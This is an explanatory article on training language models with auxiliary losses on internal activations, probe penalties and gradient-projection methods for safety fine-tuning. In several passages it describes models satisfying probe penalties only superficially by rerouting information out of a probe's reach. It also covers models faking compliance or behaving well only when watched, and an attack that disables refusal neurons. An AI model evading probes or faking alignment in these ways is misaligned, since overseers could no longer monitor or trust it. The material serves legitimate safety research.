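# How auxiliary losses on internal activations interact with task objectives during training

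## Losses on internal activations and the four ways they can turn out

An auxiliary loss on internal activations is an extra training objective that depends on what a neural network computes partway through, rather than on its final output. Engineers have used such losses since at least the mid-2010s, mostly to make networks train better or to copy what one network has learned into another. Safety researchers are now trying them on language models, hoping to make the models more honest or less harmful. The extra objective and the main one train the same network, and they sometimes favor different changes to its weights.

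A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, combines it with its own stored numbers, called parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next. The vector a layer computes for a given input is its activation, or hidden state. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The activations are computed in between, and nobody decides beforehand what any number in them should represent.

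Training sets a network's parameters by reducing a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again on fresh examples, and repeats. The task loss, which is the loss for the main job, normally depends only on the output, so it allows any activations that lead to the right output. An auxiliary loss on activations narrows that range.

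### The combined objective and where its gradient goes

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, write down the form that most work in the area uses:

L = L_task + λ·L_aux

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Du and colleagues use the auxiliary loss only to help with the main task, so for them one that has no effect does no harm. In safety work, however, the auxiliary loss usually represents something people want for its own sake.

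Now suppose the auxiliary loss takes its value from the activation at layer k. That activation depends on the parameters of layers 1 to k. It does not depend on anything higher up: change a parameter in layer k+1 and the activation at layer k stays exactly where it was, so the slope of the auxiliary loss with respect to that parameter is zero. With step size η, one step of gradient descent is therefore

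- for layers 1 to k: θ ← θ − η·(∇L_task + λ·∇L_aux)
- for the layers above k: θ ← θ − η·∇L_task

The task loss trains all the layers, but the auxiliary loss directly trains only the lower ones. It still affects the upper layers, because it changes their inputs and the task loss then adjusts those layers to the new inputs.

The auxiliary signal travels quite far down modern networks because most of them are residual, meaning that each block of layers adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work out the derivative that links one block to an earlier one. It is a product of factors of the form "identity plus something", and the identity part passes the gradient back to earlier layers unchanged. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, also saw this effect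 in practice. When they attached a loss at layer 19 of two language models with seven and eight billion parameters, classifiers trained on the original activations began to lose accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

### Probes and the AUC score

Those classifiers are called probes. The idea comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied what each layer of an image classifier had computed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At every layer they fitted a separate linear classifier, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant for each class, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. On ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error was 0.99 at the raw image, 0.77 about halfway up and 0.31 at the last residual layer. The middle layers made the classes easier to separate even though nothing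 in the training objective required them to.

Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers and designed them to measure the network without changing it. A stop-gradient between the network and the probe passes activations forward but blocks the gradient on the way back, so the probe's error trains only the probe. Without the stop-gradient, that error would also train the network, which would make it an auxiliary loss.

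Safety researchers mostly use probes to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer is toxic, and grade them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this example, AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen toxic answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 ranks the examples backwards. AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would not change it. This becomes important once the scores themselves are a training target.

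### What such a loss can require

One family of losses requires the activation to match a target vector. *FitNets* (2014) trained the middle layer of a thin, deep "student" network to predict the output of a hidden layer in a wider "teacher". This stage of training updated the student's layers from the first through the middle one, along with a small extra network that converted between the two layers' sizes. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a more recent method, REPA, as pulling the hidden states of an image generator towards the features of DINOv2, a separate vision model.

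The target can also be the activations of a frozen copy of the network, saved before further training. Both networks process the same input, and the loss is the distance between their activations. The loss and its gradient start at zero and become nonzero only once training on the task has moved the activations away from the copy's.

A third option is to have the activation predict a label. Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, has a side branch partway through the network that contributes to training and users can discard afterwards.

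Finally, the loss can be a probe's score, which training pushes down. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model, on toxic internet comments. They added a loss term equal to λ times the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe predicted from the layer 20 activations.

These requirements differ in how tightly they constrain the network. A target vector fixes every number in the activation, while a single linear probe constrains only one direction among hundreds or thousands. *FitNets* warns that guiding a deeper layer leaves the student network less flexibility, which makes the loss more likely to over-constrain it. The danger with a loose requirement is that the network has many ways to circumvent it.

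### Four outcomes

Judging how an auxiliary loss turned out requires a comparison run with the same network and data but λ = 0. It also requires a measure, other than the loss itself, of the property the loss was supposed to stand for. The four outcomes below are relative to the comparison run.

| Outcome | Auxiliary loss | Property it stood for | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Lower | Changed as intended | Any |
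| Overridden | About the same | About the same | Any |
| Superficially satisfied | Lower | About the same | Any |
| Capability cost | Any | Any | Worse |

The first three outcomes are mutually exclusive, but the fourth, reduced capability, can accompany any of them. A loss can succeed and still make the model worse at its task. Even an overridden loss can do so if its gradient interferes with learning the task without changing the targeted property. The reduction varies in size, and experimenters often set a limit on it. Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained language models against probes for harmfulness and picked from each run the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness.

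Their experiments with frozen probes are a good example of superficial satisfaction. The probe loss went to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests, graded from 0 to 1 by how much real help they gave, stayed above 0.40. Fel and colleagues put the starting models at about 0.70 on this scale, so the answers may have become less harmful, but by far less than you would expect from a loss of zero.

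The toxicity experiment is harder to classify because the toxicity rate alone can't show whether the task overrode the auxiliary loss or the model satisfied it superficially. Fine-tuning on the toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 0.22 to 0.38 without the probe penalty and to 0.35 with it. Wehner and Fritz measured this on 100 prompts and ran each condition once, so the gap is three responses. Such a small gap suggests that the task overrode the auxiliary loss. But they suspect that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores overall without changing their ranking, which would explain why the probe's AUC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942. If they are right, the auxiliary loss did fall, and the result is closer to superficial satisfaction.

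### Two toy examples

Two pieces of arithmetic show where these outcomes come from. The first uses a pair of losses from Du and colleagues. There is one parameter, θ. The task loss is (θ − 10)², so the task is best served by θ = 10. The auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. The combined objective is (θ − 10)² + λθ². Its slope is 2(θ − 10) + 2λθ, and setting this to zero gives

θ = 10/(1 + λ)

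| λ | θ | Task loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.01 | 98.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 0.01 |

At λ = 0.01 the task has overridden the auxiliary loss. At λ = 99 the auxiliary loss gets what it requires, and the capability cost is nearly total. No weight makes both losses small, because a single number cannot be 0 and 10 at once. (Even here the two do not conflict everywhere: below zero, both gradients push θ upward.)

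Real networks have many parameters, which can allow them to minimize both losses at once. In the second example, a layer has two activations, a and b, and the output is their sum. The task loss is (a + b − 1)², which is zero when the output is 1, and the auxiliary loss is a². Both losses are zero at a = 0, b = 1, so training ends there for any positive λ. The weight λ only affects how long training takes.

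Training starts at a = b = 0.5, where the task loss is already zero, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The first step lowers a to 0.4 and leaves b unchanged. The sum is now 0.9, which is too low, so the task loss pushes both numbers up. The auxiliary loss pushes a down harder, so on the second step a falls to 0.34 while b rises to 0.52. This continues until a is close to 0 and b is close to 1.

Whether this is a success depends on what the designer wanted a² to stand for. If the aim was to empty a, say to free it for another use, it is a complete success. If the aim was to stop the network from passing on the quantity that a carried, the loss is only superficially satisfied, since that quantity now travels through b and the output is the same as before. The numbers and training curves are identical in both cases.

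Fel and colleagues study a similar example. In a two-layer linear model, they block the direction that carries an unwanted feature, treating this block as the limit of a very strong penalty, and continue training. The old copy of the feature stays frozen, but a new copy grows along the direction that the output layer already uses. The correlation between the output layer's input and the unwanted feature rises from 0.02 to 0.61. The regrowth starts immediately and is faster for features that are more useful for the task, because its rate is proportional to the weight that the best linear predictor would give the feature.

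In the second toy example, the task requires the quantity. Removing it entirely would mean a + b = 0 and a task loss of 1, so moving it to b is the only way to keep both losses low. Often, though, the task has another acceptable solution. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent tends to take the path of least resistance. An intervention that blocks the only good solution therefore has to be very robust. If an acceptable alternative exists, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the alternative is to learn, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

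One of Fel and colleagues' experiments on images fits that description. They trained DINOv2 to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The labels give no reason to prefer the bird over the background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. The team then estimated the direction in the activations that separates the two backgrounds, using 64 birds pasted onto both, and penalised the classifier's dependence on it. Worst-case accuracy rose to between 93 and 97.7%. The bird was there all along as a second way to get the labels right. Even so, when they kept the penalised direction fixed, the background moved to a different one, and in the main experiments they recomputed the direction every 100 steps. (This penalty measures how the later layers use an activation,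 so its gradient reaches those layers too, unlike that of a loss on the activation alone.)

### Why safety researchers want losses on internals

In the bird example, the training labels could not express what the researchers wanted. Safety work has the same problem, and honesty is the standard example. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. Suppose a model under pressure from its user writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, when it was 11.4%. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the model lied or was wrong. To find out, the benchmark asks the model the same thing several more times in neutral terms and compares the answers. A training signal that penalizes false statements would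 penalize ignorance as well as lying.

Wehner and Fritz give this as their motivating example, since a probe may detect a lie that the text does not reveal. Libon and colleagues also worry that rewarding responses that look aligned may teach a capable model to merely appear aligned, for instance by faking compliance during training. Nanda's examples are similar: whether a model acted for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

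Some evidence suggests that the approach can work for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty that they kept refitting as the model changed. Its honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together, and the model stayed as useful as before. Its answers remained coherent, and it improved by challenging false premises or admitting things that the original model had concealed. MASK compares a model's statements with its stated beliefs and does not use the probes, so the gain counts as a success in the sense defined above.

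## When the gradients of two losses conflict

Each update lowers both the auxiliary loss and the task loss when their gradients point in roughly the same direction. If the gradients point in opposing directions, an update that lowers one loss can raise the other. Researchers have proposed several ways of altering the gradients to prevent this, and the methods differ mainly in which loss they keep from rising.

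Write g_task and g_aux for the two gradients on the parameters that both losses train (layers 1 to k, for a loss at layer k). The gradient cosine is

cos φ = (g_task · g_aux) / (‖g_task‖ ‖g_aux‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative.

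### What a step on one loss does to the other

Over a short enough step, a loss changes almost linearly. If training moves the parameters from θ to θ − η·d, for some direction d and step size η, then

L_task(θ − η·d) ≈ L_task(θ) − η·(g_task · d)

This first-order approximation leaves out terms in η², which depend on how sharply the loss curves. A step on the auxiliary loss alone sets d = g_aux and changes the task loss by −η·(g_task · g_aux), so the task loss falls if the cosine between the two gradients is positive and rises if it is negative. A step on the task loss alone changes the auxiliary loss by the same amount, because the dot product is symmetric.

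Training on the combined objective uses d = g_task + λ·g_aux. Let r be the gradient norm ratio, the length of λ·g_aux divided by that of g_task. Substituting d into the approximation for each loss gives two conditions:

- the task loss falls if 1 + r·cos φ > 0
- the auxiliary loss falls if r + cos φ > 0

When the cosine between the two gradients is −0.1, both losses fall as long as r is between 0.1 and 10, so mild conflict does no harm over a wide range of weights. If r is below 0.1, the auxiliary loss rises, and if this goes on for long, the task objective overrides the auxiliary one. An r above 10 raises the task loss, which makes the model less capable.

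To compare the methods, take g_task = (1, 0), g_aux = (−1, 1) and λ = 1. The dot product is −1, the cosine is about −0.71 and r is about 1.41. The plain sum is (0, 1). Its dot product with g_task is 0, so to first order the step leaves the task loss unchanged and lowers the auxiliary loss by η.

### Leaving the auxiliary gradient out

The simplest remedy is to skip the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the task's, as Du and colleagues do. At each step, their algorithm computes the cosine between the two gradients on the shared parameters. If it is zero or more, the update uses the sum of the gradients. Otherwise it uses g_task alone. They prove that, with small enough steps, training converges to a local minimum of the task loss. The proof does not cover speed, and on one of their toy problems the rule slowed training.

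Du and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of image classes, with one class as the main task and the other as the auxiliary task. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for unrelated ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, where it was mostly negative. For the unrelated pair, training on both tasks with a fixed weight of 1 hurt the main task throughout. The rule eventually brought accuracy back to the level of training on the main task alone, but it did not start blocking the auxiliary task until about step 15,000. They attribute the delay partly to noisy estimates of the cosine.

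In the two-vector example, the rule discards g_aux, so the update is (1, 0) and the auxiliary loss rises by η. This is fine if the auxiliary loss is only there to help the task, but it means that training ignores a safety loss whenever its gradient conflicts with the task gradient.

A rule that drops the auxiliary gradient whenever its cosine with the task gradient is negative can keep the auxiliary loss above zero even when both losses could reach zero together. In the earlier example with two activations, a and b, the task loss was (a + b − 1)², the auxiliary loss was a², and training on their weighted sum brought both to zero. After the first step, a was 0.4 and b was 0.5. The task gradient there is (−0.2, −0.2) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.8, 0), so the cosine is −0.71 and the rule drops the auxiliary gradient. Training on the task loss alone then raises a and b equally toward 0.45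 and 0.55. Their sum stays below 1, so the cosine stays negative and the rule keeps dropping the auxiliary gradient.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues study multi-task learning, where every loss matters for its own sake. They argue that conflicting gradients are harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, a combination they call the "tragic triad". The longer gradient then dominates the update. Because of the curvature, the dominant loss improves less than expected from its gradient, and the other loss worsens more than expected. They don't consider conflict harmful by itself, since a small enough step along the negative of the summed gradients still lowers the total loss.

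Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the first of the three conditions. With two losses, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute both gradients and their dot product.
2. If the dot product is zero or more, add the gradients unchanged.
3. If it is negative, subtract from g_task its component along g_aux, which is (g_task · g_aux / ‖g_aux‖²)·g_aux.
4. Subtract from the original g_aux its component along the original g_task in the same way.
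5. Add the two results and update the parameters with the sum.

In the example, the component of g_task along g_aux is −½·(−1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and subtracting it from g_task = (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5). The component of g_aux along g_task is (−1, 0), and subtracting it from g_aux = (−1, 1) leaves (0, 1). The update is the sum of the two results, (0.5, 1.5). Its dot product is 0.5 with g_task and 1 with g_aux, so both losses fall.

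PCGrad works for any two conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposite. Each projected gradient is perpendicular to the other loss's gradient, so following it does not change that loss to first order. If the gradients are exactly opposite, both projections are zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the total loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. They argue that minibatch noise makes the second outcome unlikely in practice.

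The second ending occurs in the earlier one-parameter example, with task loss (θ − 10)² and auxiliary loss θ². The cosine between the two gradients is −1 everywhere between 0 and 10, so PCGrad stops almost as soon as θ enters that range. Training that starts from θ = 20 ends near 10, where the task loss is lowest, and training that starts from −5 ends near 0, where the auxiliary loss is lowest. The weight λ, which determines the compromise in ordinary training, does not affect either endpoint.

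The weight still matters in larger networks, because PCGrad depends on the lengths of the gradients. Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026) show in *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* that when two gradients conflict, PCGrad lowers each loss in proportion to the squared length of its own gradient. In the example, the squared lengths are 1 and 2, and the losses fall by 0.5η and η. If the auxiliary loss includes its weight, the ratio of the two falls is r², so when the weighted auxiliary gradient is one tenth as long as the task gradient, the weighted auxiliary loss falls one hundredth as much as the task loss. PCGrad guarantees that the auxiliary loss falls, but the fall may be too small to notice.

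Menon and colleagues propose rescaling each projected gradient to length 1 before adding them, which makes the ratio r instead of r². They tested this on networks that learn to solve physics equations, with mixed results. On a two-dimensional wave problem, the new version cut the error in one part of the domain to 0.13, compared with 0.46 for PCGrad, whose result varied a lot between runs, and 1.08 for the plain sum. With a different sampling scheme for the training points, PCGrad had the lower error, 0.08 compared with 0.16. They also point out that neither version guarantees a conflict-free update when there are more than two losses. A designer with several auxiliary losses could add them together first, though they might still conflict with each other.

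### Projecting only one gradient

PCGrad alters both gradients, whereas altering only one gives priority to the other. If g_aux loses its component along g_task and g_task stays the same, the update is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The task loss then falls as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss, but the auxiliary loss does not fall. If instead g_task loses its component along g_aux and g_aux stays the same, the update is (0.5, 0.5) + (−1, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5), and its dot product with g_task is −0.5. The task loss rises because g_aux still has a component that opposes g_task.

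| Update | Direction | Fall in task loss (× η) | Fall in auxiliary loss (× η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only (Du and colleagues) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Project g_aux only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Project g_task only | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 2 |

The effect of λ also depends on which gradient is projected, so "gradient surgery" can mean opposite things in practice. If only g_aux is projected, increasing λ does not change how much the task loss falls, to first order. With λ = 2, the update is (1, 2), so the task loss still falls by η and the auxiliary loss now falls by η as well. If only g_task is projected, every increase in λ makes the task loss worse.

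### Four choices in safety fine-tuning

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 apply projection to the safety training of language models, and each does so differently. Their safety losses mostly score the model's output rather than its activations. The arithmetic above uses only two vectors, so it would be the same for a loss on activations, but these experiments don't directly test that case.

SafeGrad projects the task gradient. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, where a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. The safety loss compares the model's output probabilities with those of the original model on 100 safety examples. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The team measured the cosine between the customer's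 gradient and the safety gradient for different shares of harmful data:

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Projecting the customer's gradient makes sense here because harmless data does not conflict with the safety loss, so the part that projection removes comes mostly from examples the company does not want the model to learn. When between 5% and 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful prompts on average after ordinary fine-tuning. With SafeGrad the figure was 4%, and accuracy on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

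Even cosines this small can matter if r is small too. At a cosine of −0.05, projection removes a component one twentieth as long as the customer's gradient. By the condition derived earlier, a plain sum would raise the safety loss only if r were below 0.05. The KL loss has zero gradient at the start and a small one for as long as the model behaves like the original, so r may well be that low for much of the training.

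The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from projection. SafeInstr, the natural comparison, mixes the 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000. At a harmful share of 20%, it left 32.7% of answers unsafe, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on refusals and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. However, mixing gives the safety examples about a tenth of the weight of the customer's data, whereas SafeGrad gives the two gradients equal weight, so some of the improvement could come from the larger weight alone.

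OGPSA makes the opposite choice and projects the safety gradient. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to make a model safer without losing its existing capabilities. Every few steps, they compute reference gradients on small sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then remove any component of each safety gradient that lies along these reference gradients. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA does this even when the gradients don't conflict. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 1), which discards the component that would have reduced both losses. OGPSA protects general capability to first order but is not designed to improve it.

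On Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 64.3 to 57.3, but with OGPSA the score was 63.0. Accuracy on short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 0.8% without OGPSA and was 3.6% with it. As the geometry predicts, OGPSA made the safety gain slightly smaller. The score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.8 in the original model to 90.5 without OGPSA and 87.4 with it. But when the team trained on preferences between pairs of answers, the same safety score was higher with OGPSA (72.6) than without it (63.6), which the geometry of a single step does not explain. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the score on a test of robustness to altered inputs from 77.6 to 69.5, and OGPSA recovered almost none of the loss.

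*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also projects the safety gradient, but only when it conflicts with a gradient for reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The safety scores cover the written reasoning as well as the final answer. The projected safety gradient is the closest vector to the original that does not conflict with the reasoning gradient, and the update adds it to the reasoning gradient. In the example, the update is (1, 1), which makes no progress on safety. To avoid such cases, the method also starts with a larger batch of reasoning problems and selects those that conflict least with the safety gradient. This keeps more of the safety signal but weakens the protection for reasoning, because it leaves out the problems that safety training would harm most.

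On a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. Without the gradient correction, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 90.6 instead of 93.1, and the written reasoning was less safe. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, the score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 even with the correction, barely better than the 32.5 without it. The paper's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", meaning the loss of reasoning ability, is therefore too strong.

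In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) try to make models keep refusing harmful requests even after an attacker has disabled the neurons most involved in refusing. They find those neurons by fitting a linear probe at every layer, set them to zero, and train the model to refuse without them. The loss is on the output, but the neurons to remove are chosen by probing activations, so this is the closest of the four to an auxiliary loss on internals. Gao and colleagues found a negative dot product between the task and safety gradients in "a large fraction" of the fine-tuning steps. At each such step, the method picks one of the two gradients at random, projects it, and leaves the other unchanged.

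In the example, half the updates would be (1, 1) and half (−0.5, 1.5), for an average of (0.25, 1.25), halfway between the plain sum and PCGrad. Neither objective has priority on average, but at a single step the unprojected gradient can still raise the other loss, as the update (−0.5, 1.5) does. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that their update always lets both objectives progress without opposing each other.

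For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the attack that disables neurons succeeded 89% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% after NeuronGuard, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell by one point. Accuracy fell more on grade-school mathematics, where a Qwen model dropped from 65% to 58%. The team also tried the method without projection and with both gradients projected, and reports that each change either made attacks more successful or lowered accuracy.

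None of the four comparisons establishes that projection beats a plain weighted sum with a well-chosen λ.

### Noise, step size and memory

All these methods estimate the gradients from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and the noise can be much larger than the signal. Suppose that each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise three times as long. The noise leaves the dot product unchanged on average but makes each vector about √10 times longer, so a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as roughly −0.05 on average, and its sign may be wrong at any one step. Du and colleagues also tried multiplying the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, but they mostly use their simpler rule because the sign is easier to estimate than the value. Averaging the cosine over many steps shows more reliably whether two losses conflict, but it doesn't help a method that has to decide at every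 step.

The guarantees also hold only to first order. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the total rise in the reasoning loss under SAVeR² is at most (L/2)·Σ η²‖d‖², where L bounds the curvature, η is the step size, d is the update, and the sum runs over all training steps. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves this bound if the updates stay about the same length. With large steps or sharp curvature, the bound allows a large rise in the reasoning loss.

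A projection also goes out of date as the parameters change. In OGPSA's experiments with preference training, recomputing the reference gradients every five steps gave 3.35% accuracy on short factual questions. Computing them only at the start gave 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without projection. A loss on activations would face the same problem.

Finally, projection takes more memory and time. A weighted sum needs only one combined gradient, but projection needs two separate ones, each with an entry for every parameter that both losses train. For eight billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per gradient. SafeGrad avoids most of this memory use by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Yi and colleagues measured 7.3 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory for ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4 with projection, and 27.7 with the KL loss, which also needs a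 copy of the original model. OGPSA lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data to protect the same abilities took over four hours.

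## How the weight on an auxiliary loss is set

The effect of an auxiliary loss's weight depends on the size of the loss it multiplies, so a weight of 0.1 can be overwhelming in one experiment and negligible in another. Take an auxiliary loss equal to the squared distance between an activation of 4,096 numbers and a target vector. Some programmers add up the squared differences and others average them, which makes the loss 4,096 times smaller. A weight of 0.01 with the sum gives the same objective as a weight of about 41 with the average. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) makes the same point about networks that estimate depth from photographs, where the best weight depends on whether the labels are in meters or millimeters.

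### The gradient norm ratio

The gradient norm ratio r is the length of λ·g_aux divided by the length of g_task. Rescaling the auxiliary loss leaves r unchanged if λ is adjusted to compensate, for example if the loss is multiplied by 100 and λ is divided by 100. Loss values are a poor substitute for r because adding 1,000 to a loss changes its value but not its gradient.

The value of r depends on when it is measured. Training on a weighted sum settles where g_task + λ·g_aux = 0. Unless both gradients are zero there, the two terms have equal length, so r is 1 whatever the value of λ. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the task loss has its minimum at θ = 10 and the auxiliary loss at θ = 0, λ = 0.01 and λ = 99 led to opposite outcomes, but both runs end at r = 1. At θ = 5, where the unweighted gradients have equal length, r is 0.01 with the smaller λ and 99 with the larger.

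Some evidence suggests that gradient lengths deserve more attention than gradient directions. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of different vision tasks on one image with the gradients of one task on different images. It found no consistent sign that directions conflict more between tasks than between images, but lengths differed more between tasks. The difference in length also stayed fairly steady during training, which favors a fixed weight. This may not hold for every loss on activations. For example, a loss that measures the distance to a frozen copy of the network starts with a gradient of zero.

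### What Adam changes

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for that loss by the constant. Adam, the optimizer used to train most large networks, instead keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and moves the parameter by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If all the gradients become 100 times larger, m and √v also become 100 times larger, so the step stays the same.

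Elich and colleagues extend this to several losses at once. A constant weight cancels for any parameter that only one loss trains, so if a probe learns from the auxiliary loss alongside the network, λ has no direct effect on how fast the probe learns. The weight does not cancel in the shared layers, because m averages g_task + λ·g_aux and λ sets the relative contribution of the two gradients.

The weight has much less influence on the length of Adam's step, though. With g_task = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−1, 1) again, the combined gradient is (−1, 2) for λ = 2 and (−99, 100) for λ = 100. On its first step, Adam reduces each entry to its sign, so both weights produce the same update. Under plain gradient descent, the larger weight would have raised the task loss 99 times as much. Two runs with very different weights can therefore look alike under Adam, at least at first.

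The weight cancels exactly only if it is constant, because otherwise Adam's running averages mix gradients scaled by different values of λ. If each loss has its own Adam optimizer, the weight also cancels in the shared layers, so the choice of λ has no effect.

### Uncertainty weighting

Tuning the weight λ by hand takes a training run for each value tried. Kendall and colleagues proposed learning the weights during a single run by treating each loss as a measurement with an unknown amount of noise.

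Suppose the network outputs f, the label is y, and labels scatter around the output with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative logarithm of the label's probability is then, up to a constant,

(y − f)²/(2σ²) + log σ

Write L for the squared error. With two outputs whose noise is independent, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the objective becomes

L_task/(2σ_task²) + log σ_task + L_aux/(2σ_aux²) + log σ_aux

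Gradient descent adjusts both σs along with the network. Raising σ lowers the weight on that loss, and the log σ term keeps it from rising forever. To see where σ settles, hold L fixed and set the derivative to zero: −L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, which gives σ² = L. Each loss thus gets a weight of 1/(2L). Putting σ² = L back into the objective leaves, apart from a constant,

½ log L_task + ½ log L_aux

When losses are combined as a sum of logarithms, the effect of reducing one of them depends only on the proportion by which it falls. Cutting a loss from 25 to 12.5 lowers the sum by the same amount as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.005.

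| Loss | Value | Weight, 1/(2L) | Weight relative to the task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Auxiliary, hard to reduce | 25 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Auxiliary, almost satisfied | 0.01 | 50 | 250 |

This is worrying for safety. A probe penalty may stay high because the task relies on what the probe detects. The formula treats that conflict as noise and lowers the penalty's weight, even though no one decided it should count for less. It also raises the weight of a penalty that the network has satisfied trivially, perhaps by moving information to where the probe can't read it.

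In the one-parameter example, if σ is always at its best value, the objective is log|θ − 10| + log|θ|. Between 0 and 10, this is highest at θ = 5 and falls without limit towards either end, so training doesn't settle in between. A run that starts at θ = 6 finishes at 10 and overrides the auxiliary loss, while one that starts at 4 finishes at 0 with a task loss of 100. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so a language model's task loss never gets near zero and the weight on that loss stays moderate. Many auxiliary losses on activations can reach zero, so their weight can grow without limit.

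Multiplying an important loss by 100 doesn't give it more influence, because log(100·L) is just log L plus a constant. Elich and colleagues count this as a strength, since units of measurement stop mattering. But it also removes the usual way to give one loss priority over another. The noise in a label can't set that priority instead, because it is unrelated to how important the labelled property is.

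The estimated σ is also an imperfect measure of noise. In *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data with a known amount of added noise. The estimate was close to the true value when the dataset and the network were both large, but far from it when either was small.

### Losses that do not fit the formula

The derivation assumed a squared error. For classification, Kendall and colleagues use an approximation that is exact only at σ = 1. It gives the same weight, 1/(2L), but a classification loss of 2.5 would put σ² at 5, far from 1, where the approximation is exact. In practice, people often ignore the distinction. For example, LibMTL, an open-source library for multi-task training, applies L/(2σ²) + log σ to every loss.

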